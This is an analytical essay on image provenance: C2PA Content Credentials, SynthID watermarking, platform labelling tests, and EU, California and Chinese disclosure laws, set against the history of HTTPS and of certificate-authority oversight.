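Most creators value being recommended by a platform far more than having a label. On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI-made posts that lack an AI label. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule could also face restrictions (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*). Creators can regain their reach by adding the label or winning an appeal, and Instagram says the label won't reduce a post's visibility.

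Instagram's penalty for failing to disclose AI gives people who intend to deceive a stronger reason to remove manifests from their files. Instagram finds undisclosed AI posts partly through technical signals in the files, and its app now alerts creators before they publish a file that contains such signals. A manifest from an AI tool therefore helps honest creators remember the label, but it also makes dishonest ones easier to catch. In *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, Harrison Dupré (2026) doubts that Meta will enforce the rule effectively, given how much AI material is already on its platforms.

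Photographers can lose from signing too. In 2024 Instagram labeled some real photographs "Made with AI" after people retouched them in Photoshop. PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) examined the files and found that one of Adobe's AI tools left C2PA data naming Firefly, Adobe's image generator, while another AI tool left none, so similar edits could lead to different labels. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) reports similar complaints this September, including that photographs were labeled after a user removed the background in Canva.

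Such mistakes do more harm once a label, or the lack of one, affects reach. Instagram has admitted that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects that wider enforcement could produce more false alarms. For a photographer who edits with AI-assisted tools, r in the adoption rule could be negative. The photographer could offer a camera's signed record as evidence in an appeal, if Instagram's reviewers accept it.

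Gamble's *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles* lists several limits that other platforms have put on AI media. Snapchat no longer recommends wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed, and YouTube may refuse to pay for repetitive or inauthentic videos. TikTok Shop bans AI-generated material from live streams. These rules favour human-made media, but none of them gives a signed photograph more reach than an unsigned one.

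### A ranking signal for signed media

A search engine could copy Google's 2014 HTTPS signal and use a valid camera record to break ties between pictures. This reward suits the early stage of adoption because it is worth most when few people have signed. If a share q of rival pictures is signed, a signed picture wins the tie in 1 − q of cases. If 0.54% are signed, the share IPTC found on news sites, it would win more than 99% of ties. At 97%, roughly the level of HTTPS today, it would win 3%, and the signal would mainly penalize the few who hadn't signed. Ozment and Schechter argue that extras that benefit early adopters are the best at getting a technology started.

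A ranking signal for signed images would need a stricter test than whether an address begins with "https". Most of the signed images on news sites come from AI tools, so a signal that rewarded any manifest would mainly promote AI illustrations. A search engine would need to check that the signature was valid and trusted, and that the record showed the image came from a camera.

A search ranking tiebreaker for signed images would be less fair than the one for HTTPS, because iPhone owners and witnesses who need to stay anonymous would often miss out. News search would be a better place to start than general image search, since publishers can sign finished pictures themselves, but the tiebreaker would then have to accept the publisher's signature as well as the camera's.

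## What happens to a credential between maker and viewer

A search engine could reward a signed photograph only if the file still contained the manifest when fetched, and often it wouldn't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists screenshots, re-encoding and "most upload paths" among the things that strip credentials.

HTTPS involves only two parties, the site and the browser, and either can protect more connections on its own. Once browsers supported HTTPS, a site that switched immediately protected all its visitors. Chrome later began trying HTTPS first, which required no new work from site owners. Some sites put a content delivery network between themselves and the browser, but the site owner hires that company and can replace it.

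A photograph may pass through a camera, an editing program, a newsroom's publishing system, a social network and a messaging app before anyone looks at it. The photographer chooses the first two at most, and any of the five can drop the manifest. If link i keeps a share p_i of the manifests that reach it, the share that gets through the whole chain is

p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

If each of four links between maker and viewer preserves 80% of manifests, 41% reach the viewer. If 95% arrived and makers signed everything, a missing manifest would be a fair reason for doubt, but each link would have to preserve 98.7% to achieve that. If one link preserves none, improving the others has no effect.

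### What handling does to the file

Saving a JPEG again at slightly lower quality leaves the picture looking the same but changes most of the bytes that the manifest's hash covers. The table shows how the usual kinds of handling affect a credential.

| What happens to the picture | The manifest | The hash | What checking software finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone emails an exact copy | Stays | Matches | A valid credential |
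| A website removes the manifest and changes nothing else | Disappears | Would match a stored copy of the manifest | No credential |
| A website resizes or recompresses the picture and copies the manifest across | Stays | Doesn't match | A credential that fails the check |
| A website converts the picture to another format | Usually disappears | Wouldn't match | Usually no credential |
| A viewer takes a screenshot | Never enters the new file | Wouldn't match | No credential |
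| An editor crops it in a program that supports C2PA | Becomes an ingredient of a new manifest | The new hash matches the new file | A valid credential from the editing program |

The last row shows that software can change a picture without losing its history. A social network that has to shrink a photo could check the camera's manifest first, store it as an ingredient and sign the smaller copy itself. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore this. C2PA (2025) accepts that a file's history may have gaps, and argues that people can still trust the file based on who signed it last. Viewers would then rely on the network to have checked the camera's manifest properly, much as they already rely on editing programs.

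For now, people who look for credentials find very few. In 2025 the software company Digimarc released a Chrome extension that displays them. PetaPixel tried it for two weeks and found it "mostly useless" because almost no photos published online carried the data. Some of the photos without credentials had presumably lost a manifest and many more had never had one, but the extension couldn't distinguish between the two groups.

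### Why platforms remove metadata

Social networks were removing metadata long before C2PA existed, partly for good reasons. Phones can record a photo's location in the file, so a network that passed files on unchanged would reveal where many of its users live. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a proposal for authenticating photos with a blockchain, cites both a study of how Facebook removes metadata for privacy and a Twitter engineering post about a compression system that strips the camera's data.

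Size is another reason to remove credentials. A manifest can contain thumbnails, and every editing step may add another manifest. In its implementation guidance, C2PA offers a compressed form for large manifests attached to small files. A company that sends small copies of pictures to millions of phones has an interest in removing any data viewers can't see.

Credentials are often lost without anyone deciding to remove them. In *Watermarking and fingerprinting algorithms*, the Content Authenticity Initiative explains that platforms may drop manifests because their software doesn't support the standard. Image software commonly rebuilds a file from its pixels and writes back only the fields it recognises.

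Keeping the manifest while protecting privacy is possible but awkward. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the location in an "exclusion range", which the hash leaves out, so that someone can delete it later without breaking the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a Pixel photo, and a checking tool that had passed C2PA's conformance programme displayed the false location without a warning. They propose protecting the whole file and adding signatures when someone redacts it.

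### Tests of the platforms

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) tested whether credentials survive uploading. Reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that its manifest named OpenAI and disclosed the use of generative AI, and posted it to eight large platforms with the default settings. All eight stripped the manifest. Only YouTube indicated that the video wasn't real, using the label "Altered or synthetic content", which didn't mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to open.

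A test of one clip can't establish a failure rate. It also tested Meta and Pinterest on video, though they had promised to use the standard only to label AI images. TikTok and LinkedIn had promised to use it for video. The owners of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn all sit on C2PA's steering committee, so ignorance of the standard doesn't explain the result.

Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a larger test the same month that looked for labels instead of manifests. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest labelled the highest share of images, at 55%. The only videos TikTok labelled were those made with its own AI tool.

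Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and found that every platform except Instagram had improved. The next table combines its results with IPTC's explanation.

| Platform | AI files labelled, March 2026 | What the platform missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Meta's images, because it read C2PA manifests but not the unsigned IPTC field |
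| Pinterest | 67% | Google's files, because it could read only OpenAI's simpler manifests |
| YouTube | About 50% | Meta's images, for the same reason as LinkedIn |
| TikTok | About a third | Meta's images, among others |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Files with C2PA manifests, because it seemed to read only the unsigned IPTC field |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two companies' output and missed the third's, which would explain their scores of 67% if Indicator used similar numbers of files from each company. Google and OpenAI both signed their files, but with different versions of the C2PA standard. IPTC recommends that AI companies write both a manifest and the plain IPTC field so that a platform that reads either will find something, which would help honest labelling.

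Web standards also had versions, but when a browser couldn't read a site's encryption, it failed to connect, and the site's owner soon heard about it. When Pinterest fails to read Google's manifest, the picture appears as usual and nobody complains.

Young and colleagues posted an image from Microsoft Designer, signed in February 2026, to find out what viewers would see. LinkedIn displayed the "cr" mark automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the poster chose to add one. In May, the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, expressed concern about reports that Meta applied C2PA inconsistently even to images from its own AI tools.

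A platform can also label a file without preserving its credential. It has to read the provenance data on arrival to apply the label, but it can then discard the data, so anyone who downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere shares a copy without it. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users. Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, says platforms could implement C2PA tomorrow and "simply need the will to prioritize it". From January 2027, California will require large platforms to retain provenance data where technically feasible.

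### Finding a lost manifest again

C2PA's supporters address stripping with what they call durable Content Credentials, which rely on two signals that survive ordinary handling better than metadata does. One is a watermark in the pixels. The other is a fingerprint, a short list of numbers computed from how a picture looks. Unlike a hash, it should barely change when someone recompresses the picture or trims its edge.

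*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a version by the researchers Collomosse and Parsons that uses both:

1. When the maker signs the picture, software computes its fingerprint and includes it in the manifest. It also hides a watermark containing a short identifier in the picture.
2. The maker puts a copy of the manifest in an online store, and a public ledger records which identifier belongs to which manifest.
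3. Someone later finds a copy of the picture with no manifest. Their software reads the identifier from the pixels, looks it up in the ledger and fetches the stored manifest.
4. The software computes the fingerprint of the copy and compares it with the one in the manifest. If they are close enough, it accepts the manifest as belonging to this picture.

The fourth step guards against an attacker transferring the watermark from one picture to another to give the second picture the first one's history. The stored fingerprint would still describe the first picture, so the comparison should fail.

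Software can also search a database for the nearest fingerprint, which, unlike a watermark, doesn't alter the picture. But two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, and attackers can produce such matches on purpose. Young and colleagues think a person should review possible matches, which is expensive at the scale of a social network. They see fingerprints as a tool for investigators.

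In a version that C2PA (2024) presented to W3C, the web's main standards body, the browser detects the watermark and recovers the manifest itself. This would bypass the platforms and be the closest thing in media to the automatic checks browsers perform for HTTPS. It would also depend on someone keeping the ledger and the store running for as long as the picture circulates. Young and colleagues list the basic design of such stores as a question for further research, including whether there should be one central collection or many.

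### Which combinations of signals can be trusted

Young and colleagues examined what a checking tool could conclude from a file's manifest, watermark and fingerprint. The manifest might match the file, not match it or be missing. The watermark or fingerprint might lead to a stored manifest that matches, to one that doesn't, or to a place in the store with no manifest, and either check might also find nothing or fail. They listed 60 combinations, which their table sorts by confidence as follows.

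| Confidence | Combinations | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | The file's hash matches a signed manifest, either attached to the file (16) or recovered through the watermark (4) |
| Low | 10 | The watermark leads to a stored manifest, but the file's hash doesn't match it |
| Lowest | 18 | The watermark leads to no manifest, but there is a fingerprint match |
| None | 12 | Neither the watermark nor the fingerprint gives a usable result |

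These numbers count possible cases, not how often each occurs. Most files today would give no usable result, because nobody ever signed them.

The four watermark cases in the top row require the file's hash to match. Removing the manifest doesn't change the hash, because the hash doesn't cover it. Resizing the picture, recompressing it, or deleting other metadata that the hash covers does. Social networks routinely alter pictures in these ways, so a typical copy from one would fall into the second row. For such a copy, the watermark has probably led to the right manifest, but someone may have made a small edit that changes the picture's meaning and leaves both the watermark and the fingerprint intact.

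Young and colleagues recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results. Such tools would show nothing for most recompressed copies, which are the copies durable credentials are meant for. Young and colleagues also allow tools to show the recovered manifest with a warning that the file has changed, if the display clearly separates these results from high-confidence ones. That is a reasonable compromise for journalists, but ordinary viewers probably would not notice the difference.

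A platform is much better placed than its viewers to check an attached manifest against the right bytes, because it receives the uploaded file before resizing it. The repair therefore doesn't remove the need for platforms to cooperate, at least where people want proof and not just a clue.

The analysis also assumes that a company generated and signed the media on its own secure servers. Young and colleagues think a conventional offline camera can't support high confidence, because its owner may be able to tamper with the software that writes the manifest. They want cameras to write the manifest inside secure hardware.

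Some combinations of signals mislead viewers even when every signal is accurate. Suppose a politician wants to discredit a genuine photograph. An aide changes a patch of sky in an AI editor, which correctly adds an AI watermark and a manifest. A tool that reads only the watermark will report that AI made or edited the picture, while one that reads the manifest can show the original beside the edited version and mark the patch of sky, so viewers can see that the edit didn't matter. Young and colleagues call this tactic a reversal attack, and it is a strong reason not to rely on a watermark alone.

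This kind of confusion can arise without deception. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, reported in October that Google's detector had classed five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the tool, which suggests at least some of the results were wrong. Some of the politicians may also have been mistaken, because photo apps can apply AI touch-ups without the user realising.

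### SynthID becomes a shared watermark

Google first built its SynthID watermark for its own AI tools. Nvidia began using it for AI-generated video in 2025, and OpenAI adopted it for images on 19 May 2026 (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026) and for audio in July. OpenAI still attaches C2PA manifests to its images, and argues that the two systems "reinforce each other" because a manifest holds more detail and a watermark lasts longer.

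In July 2026, people were sharing a hoax image of Mitch McConnell, a US senator who had recently been in hospital, and Google's SynthID watermark exposed it as a fake. The watermark was still detectable after the image had been shared as screenshots across several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. The first screenshot would have removed a manifest.

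Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on 7 October 2026, after more than a year of limited testing. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the site recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and that Apple is due to join "soon". Previously, people had to know which company's checker to use, because the Gemini app recognised only Google's marks and OpenAI's website recognised only OpenAI's. Users must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

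Google's SynthID Detector reports either "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected", and for video and audio it identifies the marked segments. A negative answer may mean that the file came from a company outside the scheme, or that heavy editing weakened the mark. Google concedes that in very rare cases the tool may find a watermark that isn't there (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*).

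Rijo also reports that Google's own researchers tested a version of the image watermark for partner companies. Under the worst-case alterations they tried, the detector found 99.72% of marked images and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best method found 83.37%. Google says people make a million verification requests a day. If half of those files had no watermark and the public tool had the same false-positive rate, it would wrongly flag 500 files a day.

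The number of images and videos with Google's SynthID watermark rose from over 100 billion in May to over 180 billion in October, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). That is roughly 570 million new files a day, or one check for every 570 new files.

SynthID isn't universal either. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, and has released a public checker for it, so anyone with a suspicious picture may have to try at least two websites. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, cites a July 2026 Reuters analysis in which Meta's checker missed some of the company's own AI images after they were cropped.

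### Whether watermarks complete credentials or replace them

The case for replacing manifests with watermarks starts with the figures on how many manifests reach viewers. Watermarks survive the uploads and screenshots that destroy manifests, even when platforms don't cooperate. Most people looking at a suspicious picture want to know whether AI made it, and a watermark can confirm that it did without a signing history or a list of trusted certificate authorities. The podcast episode *Reality is losing the deepfake war* makes the related criticism that C2PA's designers meant it more as a metadata tool for photography than as a way to detect AI. The Verge (2026) reported that OpenAI's own help page used to warn that C2PA metadata was "not a silver bullet".

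Platforms might also find a watermark easier to use. The March test failed largely because companies wrote their metadata in different places and versions. A platform that adopted the SynthID detector could recognise files from every company in the scheme, and Google's detection service for businesses can already sort and label media. For spotting AI pictures whose makers follow the rules, watermarking seems more promising than waiting for every platform to preserve every manifest.

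The case for keeping credentials is strongest when someone disputes the result of a check. A watermark isn't signed, and it can't show that AI edited only a patch of sky. Checking a C2PA signature doesn't help anyone forge one, but an attacker with access to a watermark detector can alter a picture slightly and retest it until the mark disappears, or use the results to work out how to forge a mark. Young and colleagues call this an oracle attack, and they advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before opening a detector to the public. Google's login, daily limits and ban on automated bulk checks should slow such an attacker, but are unlikely to stop a well-equipped one.

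Watermarks also concentrate control over verification. Any company can write software that checks C2PA manifests, but checking for a SynthID watermark means asking a company that holds the detector and trusting its answer. HTTPS would have spread very differently if browsers had needed to ask Google whether each site was genuine.

The software that reports a watermark result can also cause errors. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found that when users uploaded another file in the same chat and asked again, Google's Gemini app repeated its SynthID result for the first file. Google said in July that it had fixed this. Bad software can also affect a signature check, but a second, independent program can repeat the check.

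For AI-made media, the watermark will probably become the main signal, with the manifest as a supporting record for someone who has the original file and needs to know what AI changed. Neither detects forgeries made with a model that adds no marks. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, warns that a negative result does not show that a person made the file, or even that OpenAI's tools did not make it.

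A photographer accused of faking a picture gains little from a negative SynthID result, because many AI models add no watermark. The camera's manifest is much better evidence, but copies online have usually lost it, so the photographer needs to keep the original file.

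## What the law requires

From 1 January 2027, California law will prohibit large social networks from knowingly stripping provenance data from their users' pictures. HTTPS became the default with very little legal help, and most of that help came late or covered a small part of the web.

### The rules behind HTTPS

The oldest rule was the card companies' requirement that online shops encrypt payments, which banks wrote into their contracts with the shops. Since December 2004 the requirement has been part of PCI DSS, a joint industry standard. Shops could comply by encrypting only the checkout page, and many left the rest of their sites on plain HTTP.

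On 8 June 2015 the White House budget office ordered US federal agencies, in memorandum M-15-13, to serve all their public websites only over HTTPS by the end of 2016. The memorandum set no fine. In October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security repeated the requirement in a binding directive with a 120-day deadline, so some agencies had evidently missed the first deadline.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect on 25 May 2018, lists encryption among the measures organisations should take, where appropriate, to protect personal data. It doesn't name HTTPS, but a company that collected passwords over plain HTTP would have had trouble defending itself against a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its turnover.

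These rules probably account for little of the rise in HTTPS. Federal agencies ran something like a thousand domains, and HTTPS already carried about half of all page loads by their deadline. It carried around 70% by the time European regulators could issue the new fines. The rules may have helped engineers who already wanted to switch persuade their managers. They were also easy to follow, because whoever ran a site could encrypt it without anyone else's cooperation.

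President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the US budget office to issue guidance on labelling and authenticating the government's own digital content, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Britain's Content Credentials trial is a smaller, voluntary step in the same direction.

### Europe's duty to mark AI output

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 but did not change the substance of Article 50, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin.

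Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that offer systems for generating images, sound, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as AI-made (FEDIL's *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation). Organisations that publish a deepfake must tell people that it is artificial. Someone who makes a deepfake for private, non-professional purposes doesn't have to disclose this.

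The only delay, a short one, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Usercentrics, which sells privacy compliance software. According to FEDIL, the fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and companies don't have to label material they published before the rules applied.

The European Commission will handle most enforcement for the largest generators. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most AI systems whose underlying general-purpose model comes from the same corporate group. That should cover the image tools of Google and OpenAI.

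C2PA is one way to comply with the EU AI Act, though the Act doesn't name it. The Act's recital on the subject, quoted by California's Senate Judiciary Committee in *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of provenance, logging and fingerprints as possible techniques, alone or combined. According to the law firm COBALT, the Commission has published guidelines, and companies can also follow a voluntary code of practice on marking AI content. One of the code's measures concerns digitally signed metadata, which includes Content Credentials. Goedecke traced a claim that C2PA is the Act's semi-official technology to the website C2PA Viewer, which is not connected to the C2PA coalition.

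Article 50 doesn't oblige a social network to keep the mark or show it to anyone. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer, since it lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms can take against the risks their services create, but it doesn't require them to preserve a manifest.

### California's separate duties

California's legislature has a broader plan. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of one of the bills by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes three steps: label all AI content as fake, label much real content as real, and display the labels prominently online. Each step applies to different companies and starts on a different date.

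*AI developers.* California's 2024 law, SB 942, took effect on 2 August 2026, and its replacement, SB 1000, took effect on 30 September. SB 1000 covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public in California can use (CalMatters, 2026), whereas SB 942 covered only producers of systems with more than a million monthly users. Developers must put a hidden record (a "latent disclosure") into the images, video and audio their systems make. The record must identify the company, the system and its version, the date and time, and whether the system created or altered the file. Cropping, resizing and brightness changes don't count as alterations.

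The record must also, as far as is technically feasible, be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" and work with widely recognised industry standards. No single current technique meets both requirements, since a C2PA manifest is easy to remove and only companies that hold the detector can read SynthID. The Californian wording therefore encourages developers to use the two together, as OpenAI does, though it names neither.

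Developers must also provide a free tool that lets people check a file, though they may send users to another company's tool. Google's SynthID Detector could perhaps serve several developers. Its compulsory login might be a problem, because developers must not demand more personal information than compliance strictly requires.

Senator Becker, who wrote the bill, said it mentions standards because AB 853, a 2025 law, required platforms to read provenance data only if it followed a widely adopted specification, while developers could mark their files however they liked. Platforms could therefore obey the law and still miss much of what developers marked, as they did in Indicator's tests.

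*Large platforms.* GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the platform rules, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover social networks, file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users. These companies must detect standard provenance data, show clearly whether it identifies a file as AI-made or camera-made, and let users inspect it. They also must not knowingly strip it from files that people upload or download, if keeping it is technically feasible. The 2025 version didn't mention downloads, so this addition newly covers the copies that users save, which on LinkedIn have lost their credentials.

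Much will depend on the word "knowingly", since image software often drops manifests without anyone choosing to remove them. A company that sits on C2PA's steering committee would struggle to claim ignorance, but it could still argue that keeping the data wasn't feasible. The law forbids removing the data but doesn't require the signature to remain valid, so a platform could also copy the manifest onto a resized picture, where it would fail the check.

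The definition of a large platform excludes news sites, even though most of those in IPTC's crawl had no metadata on their pictures. It also excludes browsers. A May 2025 draft of AB 853 included them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and that version might have required Google to display provenance labels in Chrome.

From the same date, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) bars websites that offer AI models for download from knowingly offering one that leaves the hidden record out of its output. The rule is aimed at models such as Stable Diffusion, whose output is normally unsigned. People who run a model on their own computers can still delete the code that adds the record.

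AB 853 also requires makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders to embed a hidden record by default, but only for devices they first produce for sale in California from 1 January 2028. The record must contain the maker's name, the device's name and version number, and the date and time. Makers have to comply only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted specifications.

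The camera rule may not require a signature. For decades cameras have written their make and model and the time into Exif, an unsigned metadata format that follows a published industry standard. Many also record a software version. AI developers must make the record hard to remove, but camera makers don't have to, so on a literal reading a camera that writes ordinary Exif data may already comply. A court could decide that the legislature meant more, since the Senate committee hoped to start "a paper trail of authenticity". Until then, a phone maker that doesn't want to sign photos can reasonably argue that it doesn't have to change anything.

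The penalty for breaking any of these rules is $5,000 per violation, and the state's attorney general or a city or county lawyer must sue to collect it. For developers, platforms and device makers, each day counts as a separate violation, so a single breach that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, unless a court treated every file as its own violation. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €100 billion could face a fine of €3 billion.

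### China's labels

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. Services that generate realistic media must add a label that people can see or hear. They must also record the service's identity and a reference number for the file in its metadata. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the service must first explain the user's responsibilities and then keep a log of the request for at least six months.

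Chinese platforms must check files for these records and add their own notices. They must label a file AI-made if its metadata identifies it as such, possibly AI-made if only the person who posted it has declared it, and suspected AI-made if the platform's own software finds signs of generation. The last notice is the closest any of these laws comes to a warning about unmarked media, though a missing record alone doesn't trigger it.

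The Chinese standard defines its own metadata field and doesn't use C2PA. The field has space for security information, but the standard doesn't require a digital signature. The measures set no fines of their own and leave regulators to punish breaches under existing laws. Unlike the Californian laws, they forbid people from maliciously removing or forging labels. The May 2025 draft of California's AB 853 would have banned tools made mainly for removing hidden records, but the final act left out the ban.

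### Why AI pictures come first

In order of starting date, the duties look like this.

| Starts | Place | Who must act | Media covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | China | AI services and platforms | AI-made |
| August 2026 (December for marking by older systems) | EU | Companies that offer AI generators, and organisations that publish deepfakes | AI-made |
| August 2026 | California | AI developers | AI-made |
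| January 2027 | California | Large platforms | Anything with standard provenance data |
| January 2027 | California | Sites that host AI models | AI-made |
| January 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Camera-made |

Only the last duty requires anyone to mark real photographs, and its wording is the weakest. Legislators were responding to deepfakes, so they started with the companies whose tools make them. Those companies are also much easier to regulate, because a rule for cameras reaches only new devices and raises harder questions about their owners' privacy.

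The likely result is that AI companies will sign nearly everything while most real photographs remain unsigned, which makes a warning on unsigned pictures less accurate. Even a strict camera rule would take years to change this. Suppose that from January 2028 every new phone in the world signed its photos, that people replaced a fifth of all phones each year, and that a tenth of owners switched signing off. After t years, up to five, the share of phones that sign would be

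0.9 × t / 5

That is 36% at the end of 2029 and 90% at the end of 2032, before platforms lose any manifests. Apple and Samsung might well apply a Californian default everywhere, because one setting is simpler than two. But they already vary some features by country, and the law gives them no reason to sign photos in Europe or Asia.

### The case for requiring signatures

Camera makers and news organisations are each waiting for the other to adopt signing first, and a mandate could end the wait. No company has the influence over photography that Google had over browsers, so a legislature may be the only body that can set one deadline for Apple, Samsung and the social networks.

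Platforms will almost certainly need more regulation before they preserve manifests, according to Goedecke, who puts the size of each at tens or hundreds of kilobytes. A network that received a billion pictures a day, each with a 100-kilobyte manifest, would have to store another 100 terabytes a day, or about 37 petabytes a year. It would gain little from this unless users asked for the data.

Goedecke also thinks a future EU law might plausibly require marks on all images. That would be a stronger rule than California's, but it would help only if it specified signed records and required platforms to keep them, which Article 50 doesn't do even for AI images.

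### Objections and replies

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, opposed AB 853 in its *Floor Alert* (2025). It argued that rigid mandates could undermine the work of C2PA and similar groups, which were still developing their standards. It also expected the camera rule to raise costs with "little demonstrated benefit", especially for cameras sold to businesses.

California's record partly supports the objection that the standards are immature. Becker told the Assembly committee that the 2024 act no longer described the leading provenance technologies accurately, and the legislature had to replace large parts of it almost as soon as it took effect. But it made the changes quickly, and none of the Californian laws names C2PA or specifies a version of its standard. TechNet itself took a "support if amended" position on SB 1000 and called its recent amendments "a notable improvement".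 Broad wording can also create loopholes, as it did with Exif.

Young and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which governments require the methods that are ready and raise their expectations as the technology improves. By that standard, the duties on AI developers and platforms seem reasonable now, since AI companies already sign their output and platforms already read some of the records. The camera duty is harder to defend in its present form. Young and colleagues want secure hardware in cameras, but AB 853 sets no security requirement at all. The May 2025 draft would have made phone makers open secure, hardware-based signing to other companies' camera apps, but that clause was dropped too. A law that produced millions of poorly protected signatures could make camera records less trustworthy than they are today.

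Another objection, partly a constitutional one in the United States, is that the state shouldn't force people to disclose how they made something. Courts have blocked two California laws on election deepfakes, one requiring platforms to remove or label certain material and the other banning distribution of some of it. Provenance rules look easier to defend, because since 1985 the Supreme Court has given governments more room to require companies to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. A hidden record that names the machine used fits that description fairly well. A compulsory visible label would be more vulnerable to challenge, and SB 1000 dropped even the duty to offer users one. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which sponsored AB 853, objected that visible labels are the easiest for ordinary people to use.

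Disclosure can still harm people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. Disability Rights California told the Assembly committee that people with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy use AI voices in place of their own speech. Marking those recordings as synthetic would misdescribe what the person had said and might reveal a disability. The legislature responded by exempting assistive systems until 2029, with a $50,000 penalty for developers who falsely claim the exemption. But from January 2029 the hidden record must state whether a system is mainly assistive technology, which could reveal a disability more directly unless the legislature changes the law again.

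Privacy is the most important objection to provenance signing in cameras. The information California requires devices to record doesn't include the owner's name or the location, and AB 853 requires makers to give users an option about the record. TechNet described this as an opt-out, but the final text is less clear than the May 2025 draft, which guaranteed an opt-out in the phone's own camera app and required makers to tell people about the setting when they first used the camera. Restoring those two clauses would answer much of the objection with few drawbacks.

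The platform rules have a gap too. They let a network discard personal information when it detects and displays provenance data, but this exception doesn't extend to the separate ban on stripping, which covers any digital signature. SB 1000 defines a digital signature as a method that identifies "the user or entity" vouching for the information. On a literal reading, a network could be breaking the law if it removed a signature that names a witness, even to protect that person. Witnesses who know the record is there can avoid the problem by removing it before they upload the picture, which California allows.

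## Who decides which signatures count, and what happens when they fail

From January 2027, California will require large platforms to look for provenance data and display what they find, but its laws don't specify whose signatures the platforms should trust. No law settled which certificate authorities (CAs) browsers should accept for HTTPS either, so browser and operating system makers decided for themselves.

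### How browser makers police certificate authorities

Mozilla, Microsoft, Apple and Google each run a root programme, a list of trusted CAs and the rules for staying on it. A CA that wants to sell to websites needs to be on all four lists, since few site owners would accept a certificate that fails in Safari or Chrome.

Many of the rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers vote on common requirements. The Forum can't punish anyone, but a root programme can remove a CA that breaks its rules. The rules are detailed, and outsiders check whether CAs follow them. According to TrustList's *Taiwan's TWCA reissues certificates after a serial-number finding*, researchers found only about 24 random bits in the serial numbers of one Taiwanese CA's own certificates. The Forum requires 64, because a predictable serial number can help an attacker prepare a forgery in advance.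 The CA's customers had until 6 November 2026 to install replacements. The German CA D-Trust had to file a public incident report when it uploaded its audit letters 12 days after the deadline in January 2026 (Martorano, 2026, *Delayed publication of audit attestation letters in the CCADB*).

Since 2018 Chrome has also required CAs to publish every new certificate. The CA sends the certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed, dated receipt. Chrome rejects a certificate without receipts. A log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains, which it publishes. Removing an old entry would change that final hash, so the operator can't do it unnoticed. Proving that a certificate is in a log of n entries takes about log₂ n hashes, or 30 for a billion entries. Domain owners can watch the logs for certificates that somebody else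 obtained for their domains.

### Three removals

In the summer of 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one of them, for Google's sites, to intercept traffic from around 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not disclose it. The break-in became public in late August, after a user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys Google's sites used. Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days, and the company was bankrupt before the end of September.

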